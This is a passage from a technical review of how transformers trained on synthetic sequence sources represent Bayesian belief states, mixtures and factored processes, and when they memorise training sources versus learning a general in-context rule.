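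Attention also mattered late in the network. When Agarwal and colleagues disabled it in the last two layers of the HMM model, the error rose about 21-fold on sequences with 20 predictions, the length used in training, and more than 60-fold on sequences with 50. In the pairing task, attention patterns changed little late in training, but attention outputs became better at distinguishing cases where only a few options remained.

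In both this account and the constrained update, attention gathers information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward network transforms it into something closer to the exact belief. The two differ in how much of the calculation attention does. In the Mess3 networks, the attention weights apply the fading factor, and the resulting weighted sum is already close to the correct belief. The weights depend on distance and hardly at all on which tokens are present. In the wind tunnels, attention depends strongly on content, and the feed-forward layers seem to do more of the arithmetic.

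The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Mess3 always has the same transition probabilities, so attention can decay with distance at the same rate for every sequence. In the HMM task, the right decay changes with the source, and the network has to use the header to find it. The wind-tunnel models also have six or nine layers, so they can alternate between attention and feed-forward steps. Agarwal and colleagues identify only general roles for these layers and don't predict the weights, whereas Piotrowski and colleagues could calculate how fast attention should fade before looking at a network.

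A follow-up experiment supports the idea that networks rely on relationships they can build into their weights. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained a transformer on two types of sequence. One type came from a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. The other came from an arbitrary pairing of 16 inputs with 16 outputs. If the two types are equally common, three pairs that fit the same rotation raise the probability of a rotation to 0.995. The network learned to tell the types apart when the tokens always stood for the same numbers, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. It failed when the symbols were reassigned for every sequence, even though a header gave their new order, and the error rose to 1.28 bits. With arbitrary symbols whose meanings stayed fixed throughout training, the error was only 0.009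 bits.

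## How are several possible or simultaneous sources represented?

Most of the networks described so far learned a single fixed HMM, but training data can also involve several sources. In some datasets, one source is picked at random for each sequence and generates all of it, so an observer has to infer which source is active. In others, several processes run in parallel and jointly produce every token, so an observer has to track all of them at once.

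### Which of two coins?

Take another mirror-image pair of coins, like the pair in the first section, but with biases of 0.3 and 0.7. Each is equally likely to produce the whole sequence. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability that it is the second coin is

$$\frac{0.7^h\,0.3^t}{0.7^h\,0.3^t+0.3^h\,0.7^t}=\frac{1}{1+(3/7)^{h-t}}.$$

Seven heads in ten flips give $h-t=4$ and a probability of 0.967 that the coin is the one that lands heads 70% of the time. The forecast for heads is then $0.967\times0.7+0.033\times0.3\approx0.687$. The belief is a single number, so it can be plotted as a point on a line between certainty about one coin and certainty about the other. Each head moves the point toward the 70% coin, and each tail moves it back.

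When each sequence in a dataset has its own source, the data form a nonergodic mixture. A source is ergodic if one long enough sequence reveals all its statistics. The two coins together are not ergodic, because every long sequence has about 30 or 70 per cent heads, while the data as a whole have 50 per cent.

Predicting a mixture can take far more memory than predicting any of its parts. In *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, Crutchfield (2025) works through the case of a coin whose bias is either 1/4 or 3/4. Predicting a known coin requires no memory, but an unknown one leads to infinitely many belief states, because the belief depends on heads minus tails, which can be any whole number. No finite sequence identifies the coin with certainty, and a chance run can shift the belief back towards the wrong one. With biases of 0.3 and 0.7, ten flips favour the wrong coin about 5 per cent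 of the time.

Crutchfield also mixes two sources in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the last token. One never emits two 0s in a row and the other never emits two 1s in a row. Otherwise, each emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. A 00 or a 11 identifies the source, but 0101 fits both equally well, and the next token is then 0 with probability 0.75. If a 00 had appeared earlier, however long ago, that probability would be 1. So no fixed number of recent tokens is always enough to calculate the next token's probabilities.

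### How the loss falls as evidence builds up

If each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, with heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the optimal loss is 1 bit on the first flip and 0.981 bits on the second. It then falls towards 0.881 bits, the value for a known coin. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) calculated the optimal loss at each position for several sources, including a pair of biased coins, and trained transformers on the same data. During training, the networks' loss approached the calculated value at each position.

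How well a network predicts one source depends on the other sources in its training data. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on sets of coins with evenly spaced biases, then tested them on the fair coin from the set. If the biases are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the best forecast before any flips is 0.5, which is exactly right for the fair coin. After one head, the forecast rises to 0.583, because the coin with bias 3/4 is now more likely. The average loss on the fair coin rises from 1 bit to 1.020 bits after one flip and 1.031 bits after two. It falls again only after enough flips to make the biased coins unlikely. The trained networks' loss followed this predicted rise and fall. With more coins in the set, the later fall is slower, as it is for a coin whose unknown bias can take any value in a continuous range.

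In these experiments, networks without a start token did not even roughly match the optimal loss at the first few positions. They used rotary encoding, so, as explained earlier, they had to make the same forecast after H as after HHH without a start token. Under the two-coin rule, the forecast should be 0.58 after H and 0.671 after HHH.

Two coins can each produce any sequence, so a sequence identifies its coin only gradually. Other sources differ in the tokens they use. Riechers and colleagues built two artificial texts out of filler words and a name, which was always "Mr. Dursley" in one and "Mr. Wonka" in the other. A trained transformer's predictions were uncertain at the first name and confident at every later one. A transformer can do this with an induction head, an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. But a recurrent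 network, which has no attention, nearly matched the transformer's loss at every position, so we can't tell from the loss which mechanism a network uses.

### One block of beliefs per source

When the possible sources are HMMs, an observer has to estimate which source is active and also which latent state it is in. Ray and colleagues handle both by joining the sources into one larger HMM. For two sources A and B, its matrix for token $v$ is

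$$T^{(v)}=\begin{pmatrix}T_A^{(v)}&0\\0&T_B^{(v)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros prevent any move from a latent state of A to one of B. The belief state then consists of two blocks,

$$\eta=(w_A\,b_A,\;w_B\,b_B),$$

where $w_A$ is the probability that A is active and $b_A$ is the belief about A's latent states on the assumption that it is.

The usual update rule treats these parts separately. Each of $b_A$ and $b_B$ changes exactly as it would if its source were the only one. The weights change according to how well each source predicted the token. If $P_A(v)$ and $P_B(v)$ are the probabilities that the two sources gave to token $v$, the new weight of A is

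$$w_A'=\frac{w_A\,P_A(v)}{w_A\,P_A(v)+w_B\,P_B(v)}.$$

One example uses the two versions of Mess3 from earlier sections, with equal priors. The noisy one has $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$, and the steady one has $\alpha=0.85$ and $x=0.05$.

| Tokens so far | Weight of noisy source | Its block | Weight of steady source | Its block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 |
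| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.425, 0.038, 0.038 |
| 00 | 0.368 | 0.270, 0.049, 0.049 | 0.632 | 0.616, 0.008, 0.008 |
| 01 | 0.651 | 0.205, 0.334, 0.111 | 0.349 | 0.124, 0.207, 0.018 |

The first token leaves the weights on the two sources unchanged, because both sources give every first token a probability of one third. After a 0, the steady source gives another 0 a probability of 0.674 and the noisy source gives it 0.392, so a repeat shifts weight toward the steady source and a change shifts it toward the noisy one.

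The three numbers in a block add up to its weight. In a three-dimensional plot, blocks with the same weight lie on a triangle, and the triangles for different weights differ in size and stack into a pyramid with its tip at zero. Every triangle contains the fractal of belief states for the block's source. As evidence accumulates, the points for the true source usually move towards the full-sized triangle, while those for the other source move towards the tip. The six numbers in the two blocks add up to 1, so the complete belief state can vary in five dimensions.

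### Testing the prediction with two Mess3 sources

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on an equal mixture of two Mess3 sources with different settings. Each sequence had a start token followed by 127 tokens from one source. Both sources used the same three tokens, so no single token could identify the source. A linear probe on the activations after the third layer recovered the five-dimensional belief states with an $R^2$ of about 0.985 on held-out sequences.

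The same type of probe reached about 0.45 on an untrained network, because even random weights pass along some information about recent tokens, which largely determine the beliefs within each block. The baseline for the trained network's result is therefore 0.45. During training, the probe's error fell along with the excess loss in every layer after the first.

PCA gave a result consistent with this. When Ray and colleagues kept only the sequences in which the evidence clearly favoured one source, fewer components explained most of the variance, as expected if one block has shrunk almost to nothing.

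The mixture is a stricter test than a single Mess3 source, such as the one Shai, Marzen and colleagues used, where the next-token forecast completely determines the belief state. The mixture's forecast consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it varies in only two dimensions, while the belief state varies in five. For example, a forecast that slightly favors 0 could mean that the noisy source is probably in its first latent state, or that the steady source is active and its latent state is uncertain. The next token would change the beliefs differently in the two cases. The probe's success therefore shows that the activations contain information that matters only for predicting tokens after the next one.

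The theory allows arrangements other than scaled blocks. Ray and colleagues point out that a network could store a full-sized triangle for each source and keep the weights in a separate direction. For two Mess3 sources, this would also take five dimensions, two for each triangle and one for the weights. A linear probe could not recover the scaled blocks from this arrangement, because that would require multiplying each belief by its weight. The close linear fit therefore favours the scaled form, although fitting both arrangements to the same activations would test this more directly.

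The low-dimensional geometry also depended on the initial weights, and appeared most cleanly when they were small. Ray and colleagues suggest this is related to the difference between "rich" and "lazy" training. Rich training reshapes the activations, while in lazy training the weights stay close to their initial values and the network mostly learns to use the random features it started with. If this is the reason, a network with larger initial weights could make similar forecasts from much less orderly activations.

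### Following several processes at once

In a mixture, the sources' latent states are alternatives, so their numbers add. A mixture of two Mess3 sources therefore has $3+3=6$ latent states. If both sources run at the same time, every combination of their states is possible, so the numbers multiply to give $3\times3=9$ joint states.

A smaller case shows the two ways of representing such beliefs. Suppose that two independent processes have two latent states each. The first is in its state 1 with probability 0.8 and the second is in its state 1 with probability 0.6. A joint representation holds the probabilities of all four combinations:

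| First process | Second process | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| state 1 | state 1 | 0.48 |
| state 1 | state 2 | 0.32 |
| state 2 | state 1 | 0.12 |
| state 2 | state 2 | 0.08 |

A factored representation holds only 0.8 and 0.6. If the processes are independent, it loses no information, because multiplication restores the table. Adding the table's first two rows recovers 0.8, and adding its first and third rows recovers 0.6.

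The factored form fails when the beliefs about the two processes are correlated. If the processes are known to be in the same state, with both states equally likely, the four joint probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. If nothing is known, they are 0.25 each. Both cases have the factored form (0.5, 0.5), so a predictor that kept only those two numbers could not distinguish the cases.

For $N$ processes whose belief states have $d_1,\dots,d_N$ entries, the two representations need

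$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}d_n-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{N}(d_n-1)$$

dimensions. For two Mess3 processes, these numbers are 8 and 4. For ten, they are 59,048 and 20.

### Five processes behind one token

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which form a transformer learns. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, which a single qubit can generate. At each step, each Mess3 process emitted one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk emitted one of four. They gave each of the $3^3\times4^2=432$ possible combinations an arbitrary number, and a start token brought the vocabulary to 433. The network received only these numbers, with nothing to indicate which combinations shared a symbol.

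Each of the five belief states has three entries, so a joint representation would vary in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions and a factored one in $5\times2=10$. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about all five processes, which is compatible with either form because a linear map can also extract each process's beliefs from a joint representation by summing the right entries.

PCA can distinguish between the two possibilities. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the final activations. The number dropped below 10 early in training and then settled at about 10 or 11. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions.

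The main network had a width of only 120, so it could not have held the full joint representation, which needs 242 dimensions. Shai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a width of 480, and the network still learned the factored form.

They also tested whether the processes occupied separate directions by varying the symbols of one process, holding the other four sequences fixed, and finding the directions in which the activations changed. If the five sets of directions are at right angles, the dimensions counted for each process should add up to the total for all five together. After training, the sum was 14 and the total was 12, so the sets were almost, but not completely, separate. The overlap had disappeared mainly from the two strongest directions for each process, which carry most of the belief geometry.

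The separation begins in the token embeddings, before any attention. The learned embeddings of the 432 ordinary tokens lay mostly in about 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk, which is exactly enough to specify one symbol from each process. During training, the embeddings had in effect come to encode which tokens share a symbol.

The readout may explain part of this result. The probability of a token is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The readout also computes scores on a logarithmic scale by adding contributions from the activation, which suits a factored arrangement. Perfect scores would take at most 12 dimensions. A joint representation therefore offers no advantage at the last layer of a network predicting independent processes.

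Recurrent networks trained on the same data gave less clear-cut results. A simple recurrent network of width 32 also needed about 10 dimensions, but one of width 64 needed about 16. LSTMs of width 32 spread their variance more widely. All the results were still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

### When the processes depend on each other

A factored form can be lossless even when the processes depend on each other. Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that each process's symbol determined which settings the next process used. Every token still revealed all five symbols, so an observer could update the belief about each process separately. In the trained network, about 10 dimensions again accounted for 95 per cent of the variance.

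Replacing each token, with probability $\varepsilon$, by a random one made the factored form lossy. The observer cannot tell whether a given token is genuine, and this uncertainty makes its beliefs about all the processes depend on one another.

As a simplified case, suppose that two processes each have two equally likely states. Half of all tokens are random, and the other half are genuine and reveal both states. If a token indicates state 1 for both processes, the probability that both are in state 1 is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.25=0.625$, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.125. Each process separately has probability 0.75 of being in state 1. If the observer then learns that the first process is in state 1, the token was probably genuine, and the probability for the second rises to $0.625/0.75\approx0.833$. A factored belief would leave it at 0.75.

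Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.5. In every case, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, as if the processes were independent. Up to $\varepsilon=0.05$, the networks then stayed close to the factored form. At 0.1 and above, they gradually used more dimensions as the loss continued to fall. Even when half the tokens were random, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

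Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a tendency of training to reach some solutions before others, even when the others predict better. The networks did pass through a lossy factored stage before their forecasts improved further, which fits that interpretation. But the factored beliefs also account for most of what can be predicted, and the correlations add a smaller improvement, so training that learned the most useful things first would produce the same order without any bias towards separate parts. The dimension count also leaves out 5 per cent of the variance, which could include correlations stored in weak directions.

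The final number of dimensions is harder to interpret. The main experiments used networks of width 120, and this limited space may have made a fuller representation less likely at high noise levels. The factored form also may not be the end point, since the slow expansion might have continued with more training.

### What the artificial sources leave untested

The main factoring experiments used sequences of only eight tokens. Shai and colleagues found similar results with 33 and 101 tokens, but longer sequences from the same processes are not much harder, because earlier tokens quickly lose their relevance. With the Mess3 settings they used, only about 0.25 per cent of what a token reveals about the latent state remains after ten steps. The experiments therefore do not show whether networks keep processes separate when the relevant evidence is spread over hundreds of tokens.

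The data also suited the theory. There were exactly five processes, every combination of symbols had its own token, and each process's next-symbol forecast determined its belief state, so forecasting accurately required all the information in the beliefs. A harder test would use processes like RRXOR, where different beliefs can lead to the same forecast, or tokens that reveal only some of the symbols.

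The mixture experiment is similarly limited because it used two sources of the same type with equal priors. Ray and colleagues expect that larger collections would include groups of sources that share most of their structure, so an observer would first identify a group and then a source within it. Their theory also covers mixtures in which each possible source is made of several simultaneous processes. It predicts that a network would represent the processes in separate directions and scale those belonging to each source by that source's probability.

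## When does the network memorise its sources, and when does it learn a rule that works on new ones?

A network trained on two sources can store both in its weights and use the current sequence to work out which one produced it. This is the best strategy for its training data, but it fails on a third source. With thousands of training sources, storing them all becomes harder, and a rule that works for any source of the same kind predicts almost as well. Whether the network memorises its sources or learns the rule depends on the number of sources, the size of the network and the length of training.

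### Random strings, where only memorising helps

The extreme case is a fixed set of uniformly random strings. No token in such a string helps to predict another, so there is no rule to find. The network can get its training loss below that of a uniform guess only by memorising the strings.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a transformer can store by training it on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. A trained network's predictions can be used to compress the training set, and the amount memorised is the number of bits this saves compared with 704 per string.

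Networks with enough capacity memorised small training sets completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This maximum averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 bits with 32-bit weights, so most of the added precision did not store data.

One network with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete strings. If it trained on ten times as many strings, it could memorise only about 70 of each string's 704 bits on average. Memorising raises the loss on new random strings, because any prediction other than a uniform one has an expected loss above 11 bits per token.

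*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to data with random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.5 bits is not universal.

Real text has patterns that carry over to new text. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the loss on new text rose as the training set approached the network's capacity, then fell quickly once the training set exceeded it. They suggest that a network with no room for individual examples has to save space by storing what the examples have in common.

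### Frequencies and transitions

A network trained on Markov chains can memorise its source chains or learn a rule that works on new ones, and the ideal version of each strategy can be calculated. A predictor can use token frequencies (one-point statistics) or transitions (two-point statistics). In the sequence ABACABBA, from a chain with three tokens, the token frequencies are four As, three Bs and one C. The current token is A, so the relevant transitions are those from the three earlier As, which were followed by B, C and B.

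| Next token | Forecast from frequencies | Forecast from transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/11 ≈ 0.45 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| B | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| C | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

Both columns use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary observation of each token. The transition column applies the rule only to the tokens that followed an A. If all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, this column gives the best possible forecast for a new chain.

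### The statistical induction head

A transformer can collect these transition counts with two attention layers. In ABACABBA, the steps are:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position before it and copies that token into a separate set of directions in the residual stream. Positions 2, 4 and 6 now hold "B, preceded by A", "C, preceded by A" and "B, preceded by A".
2. In the second layer, the last position sends out a query for its own token, A. The keys come from the copied tokens, so the query matches positions 2, 4 and 6.
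3. The head gives each match a weight of one third and averages the tokens found there. The result is two thirds B and one third C.
4. The feed-forward network and the readout turn this average into scores for the next token.

This circuit is a statistical induction head, which averages over every token that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. As with coin flips, the average does not include the number of observations. To get from 2/3 to the correct forecast of 1/2 for B, the network also needs the number of matches, which here is only three.

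In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) gave explicit weights for this circuit and showed that training produces it. They trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks on chains with a vocabulary of two or three tokens, drawing a new chain for every sequence so that there was no fixed set to memorise. The networks first gave all tokens equal probability, then used token frequencies, and then switched rapidly to using transitions between tokens. Attention was nearly uniform at the start and had the two-step pattern above by the end.

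The frequency rule may delay learning of the better transition rule. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains whose token frequencies were useless for prediction, the networks learned the transition rule faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

### Why the switch is sudden

Each half of an induction head is nearly useless without the other. The first layer's copies of the previous token help only if a later layer uses them, and that later layer has nothing to match until the copies exist. This is a reason to expect training to get stuck at the frequency rule.

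Gibson and colleagues used their reduced attention-only network to work out how training escapes. Two numbers matter most: the strength $\delta$ with which the first layer attends to the previous token, and the strength $\beta$ with which the second layer looks for matches. A simple approximation makes the benefit proportional to the product $\beta\delta$, which gives no push at all when both are zero. A more careful calculation finds a small push on each:

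- In a random ten-token chain, the chance of returning to the same token after two steps averages 10.8 per cent instead of 10. Attending to the previous token therefore improves the forecast slightly, which increases $\delta$.
- If B tends to follow A, the averages that the first layer computes at positions with a B contain slightly more As than usual. Looking for the current token in those averages therefore helps a little, which increases $\beta$.

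Both numbers grow slowly until the attention weights become sharp, and then the loss drops abruptly. To test this, Gibson and colleagues removed the direct push on $\delta$ by resampling the second-to-last token of each sequence. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also correctly predicted how sequence length affects the timing in the reduced network, but this prediction failed with rotary position encoding, which their main network uses.

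### Four strategies for a fixed set of chains

In the main experiments, Gibson and colleagues drew $K$ ten-token chains before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence was a new sample from one of these chains. The network could memorise the $K$ tables of transition probabilities, but it could not benefit from memorising sequences.

The two-layer network's forecasts nearly always resembled one of four strategies, which *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had identified earlier. A smaller example shows how they differ. Suppose there are only two training chains, each with two tokens. One repeats its last token with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After AAA, the strategies forecast another A with these probabilities:

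| Strategy | Method | Forecast for A |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from frequencies | Count the As | 0.80 |
| Generalise from transitions | Count what followed each A | 0.75 |
| Memorise, using frequencies | Identify the chain from token frequencies, then use its stored table | 0.50 |
| Memorise, using transitions | Identify the chain from transitions, then use its stored table | 0.89 |

Both chains produce As and Bs equally often in the long run, so their frequencies can't be used to distinguish the chains. After three tokens, the transitions give a probability of 0.988 that the sequence came from the chain that repeats.

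Memorising with transitions is the best strategy for the training chains because recognising a known table takes less evidence than estimating a new one. With 128 training chains, the ideal memorising predictor nearly reaches its final accuracy after about 100 tokens, while the ideal generalising predictor needs about 10,000 to match it. This advantage disappears on new chains. If a new chain repeats its last token half the time, a predictor that puts nearly all its weight on one of the two training chains has an average loss of 1.74 bits per token, compared with an optimum of 1 bit.

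### Identifying the strategy

Gibson and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to identify a network's strategy. The most direct was the divergence between the network's forecasts and those of each ideal predictor, averaged over sequences from training chains and from new ones. New chains are essential because a memorising network and a generalising one can make similar forecasts on long sequences from the training chains.

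They also measured three features of the attention weights: how much the first layer attends to the previous token, how much the second layer attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, and how many positions each layer effectively averages over. The first layer averages broadly in both frequency strategies and focuses on the previous token in both transition strategies. The two transition strategies differ in the second layer. In a generalising network, this layer attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, as an induction head should, while in a memorising network it averages over nearly all positions.

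Circuit tracing, which also revealed the frequency-counting circuit described earlier, showed which connections each strategy needs. Gibson and colleagues checked the results by disabling all the other connections at once, and the networks kept much of their performance. The check worked less well for memorising networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, which needed many additional connections.

### How a network recognises a chain

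The circuit for memorising with transitions has three stages, which Gibson and colleagues call encoder, pool and decoder. The first attention layer and feed-forward network turn each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i).$$

The second feed-forward network combines this average, called the task vector, with the current token to produce the forecast.

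The encoding has to be nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were the sum of one vector for the earlier token and one for the later token, the average would depend only on how often each token occurs. Long sequences of the forms ABABAB… and AABBAABB… would then have the same task vector, although their transitions are different.

Gibson and colleagues tested whether the task vector determines which table the network uses by taking the vectors from sequences of one chain and inserting them while the network processed sequences from another. The network then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current token of the new sequence. The researchers also fitted linear decoders to the task vectors and found more information about which training chain was active than about the transition counts. The vectors therefore play a similar role to the weights on alternative sources in the mixtures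 of the previous section.

This type of circuit can also generalise. In a simplified version, the task vector had about 100 dimensions, enough for a whole ten-by-ten table. When trained on a very large number of chains, this network learned the general transition rule without an induction head. With few chains, it memorised them even though it had room for the table.

### Two thresholds in the number of chains

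What the networks did after their early phase of forecasting from token frequencies depended on $K$:

| Number of training chains | Course of training after the frequency rule |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises, at first using frequencies and then gradually transitions |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Suddenly learns the general transition rule, then slowly replaces it with memorised chains |
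| Above about 7,000 | Learns the general transition rule and keeps it |

In the middle range, the network shows transient generalisation. As training continues, its loss on new chains falls and later rises, while its loss on the training chains keeps falling.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold at 94 to a race between two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer as $K$ increases. Suppose the network's forecast is a mixture of the two circuits' forecasts,

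$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training increases the weight $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ predicts better than circuit $b$. The weight also scales how strongly each circuit learns. At $\vartheta=0.9$, the training signal is multiplied by 0.9 for circuit $a$ and by only 0.1 for circuit $b$. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would have reached a lower loss.

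Experiments support this explanation. At $K=94$, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, while others had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention to a tenth of its normal rate roughly doubled the threshold. This did not change the network's structure or what it could compute, so limited capacity cannot explain the shift. Giving the network the identity of the true chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

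The evidence for the threshold at 7,000 is less direct. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks kept the general rule before their training loss fell below what that rule can achieve. This time grew roughly as $1/(7000-K)^2$, so halving the distance between $K$ and 7,000 quadrupled it. They also found that the fraction of chains each network memorised declined beyond about 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reached zero at about 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, and no finite experiment can show that a network will never memorise.

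They attribute this upper threshold to limited capacity, especially in the decoder. In the simplified circuit, adding a layer to the encoder barely changed the threshold, but removing a layer from the decoder lowered it about tenfold. At the 3.5 bits per weight from the random-string results, the main network's roughly 91,000 weights could hold some 320,000 bits. Divided among 7,000 chains, this is about 46 bits per chain, or half a bit for each of a chain's 90 free probabilities. That is too little to store every table usefully, but enough for a few hundred of them. Total storage therefore does not explain why the network would memorise none, which fits the finding that retrieving the tables is harder than storing them.

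A network can learn a rule that works on new chains even if its training chains are not all drawn independently. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025), networks trained on a single chain quickly overfitted. Networks trained on that chain with its tokens randomly relabelled for different sequences generalised about as well as those trained on a new chain every time. Relabelling a ten-token chain can produce about 3.6 million different transition tables.

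### Following whole training runs with PCA

Transient generalisation also occurs with other kinds of data. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 16 examples. Each example paired eight input numbers with an output, a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Every example in a sequence used the same set of weights, called a task, which came from a fixed pool of $M$ tasks.

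Here too, the two ideal strategies have exact formulas. The memorising strategy averages over the $M$ training tasks, with more influence for tasks that better fit the examples so far. The general strategy is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the examples and pulls the estimate towards zero. It is optimal if the weights can be any values drawn from a bell-shaped distribution.

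At regular points in training, Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions for the same 512 sequences. They treated each resulting list of 8,192 numbers as one point, so each training run became a path through the space of possible predictions. They then applied PCA to the paths for all values of $M$ together. Unlike PCA of activations, this method describes the networks' predictions rather than their internal states.

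The second principal component roughly followed the difference between ridge regression and memorising. With few tasks, the paths went straight to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, they bent towards ridge regression before ending near the memorising solution. With 362 or more tasks, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

The first two components captured only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and PCA can produce smooth curves even from random walks. The interpretation is more convincing because Carroll and colleagues calculated where the two ideal strategies lie on the plot without using them to find the components. The loss on new tasks also fell as the paths approached ridge regression and rose as they moved away from it.

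### Trading loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, under certain conditions, the evidence against a solution after $n$ training examples is approximately

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A solution is simple in this sense if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can be preferred at first and a more accurate one later.

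Suppose that memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 per example but is 20 units more complex than the general rule. The general rule is preferred until $n$ reaches about 20,000. With more tasks to memorise, the general rule comes closer to optimal and the memorising solution becomes more complex. If the loss advantage halves to 0.005 and the difference in complexity doubles to 40, the switch to memorising comes at about 91,000 examples.

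To estimate $\lambda$, Carroll and colleagues made small changes to the weights of trained networks and measured how much the loss increased. The complexity of the memorising networks rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detours began, as the explanation requires. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, possibly because those networks had not fully memorised them.

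The trade-off also applies to coin-like sources. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on draws from $D$ urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. An urn is equivalent to a biased coin with several sides, and the general rule is Laplace's rule for each colour. They modelled the network's forecast as a mixture of the memorising and generalising forecasts, with the log-odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps given by

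$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss that memorising saves, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is the penalty for its extra complexity, which they estimated by compressing the code and data needed for each strategy. After they fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to some of the training runs, the formula predicted the networks' forecasts very closely in other runs too. Their experiments also confirmed its prediction that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of urns.

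### What would distinguish the explanations

A race between circuits and a trade-off between loss and complexity can each explain why a network learns a general rule and later switches to memorising, but learning speed matters in itself only in the race. Slowing one circuit's learning doesn't change the loss or complexity of the finished solutions, so if only those two quantities mattered, there would be no reason for the threshold at 94 to move. Slowing the circuit did move it, and networks trained on the same data with different random seeds ended up with different strategies. Both results favour a race at that threshold. The experiment that gave the network the chain's identity is less informative, because it also made the memorising solution simpler.

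A trade-off may still govern the later switch from a general rule to memorised chains. This explanation differs from the capacity explanation mainly when there are very many sources. If capacity is the limit, networks above the upper threshold should keep the general rule however long they train, whereas under the trade-off they could eventually switch as long as memorising still lowers the loss. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many urns, but Carroll and colleagues saw no departure from ridge regression above their threshold and could not determine why. Much longer training on more than 7,000 chains would help to settle this, especially if the experiment also varied the size of the decoder.

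In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether competing circuits are necessary. They studied kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples and cannot develop circuits. On the regression task, these machines also learned the general rule first and then lost it as the number of training examples grew.

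One proposed explanation is that the general rule is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. A kernel machine first learns the average of the training tasks, then terms that depend on how the tasks are spread around that average, which is nearly enough for ridge regression. It learns the finer details that identify individual tasks last, so on this view a network that generalises has not finished fitting its training data.

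This shows that transient generalisation can occur without a race between circuits, but it does not explain the results at 94 chains. A kernel machine has no random initial weights, so it cannot learn different strategies from the same data, as Gibson and colleagues' networks did.

Turnbull and Simon also used the regression task to test a prediction their theory makes about transformers. They kept the number of training tasks the same but removed some of the finer statistical details that distinguish the tasks from a bell-shaped distribution. The transformers then took much longer to memorise the tasks, so memorisation depends on more than the number of sources. A similar test for Markov chains would keep $K$ fixed and change only how the chains are distributed. If the thresholds at 94 and 7,000 moved substantially, an explanation based on the number of chains alone would be incomplete.

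## What can principal components and linear probes prove?

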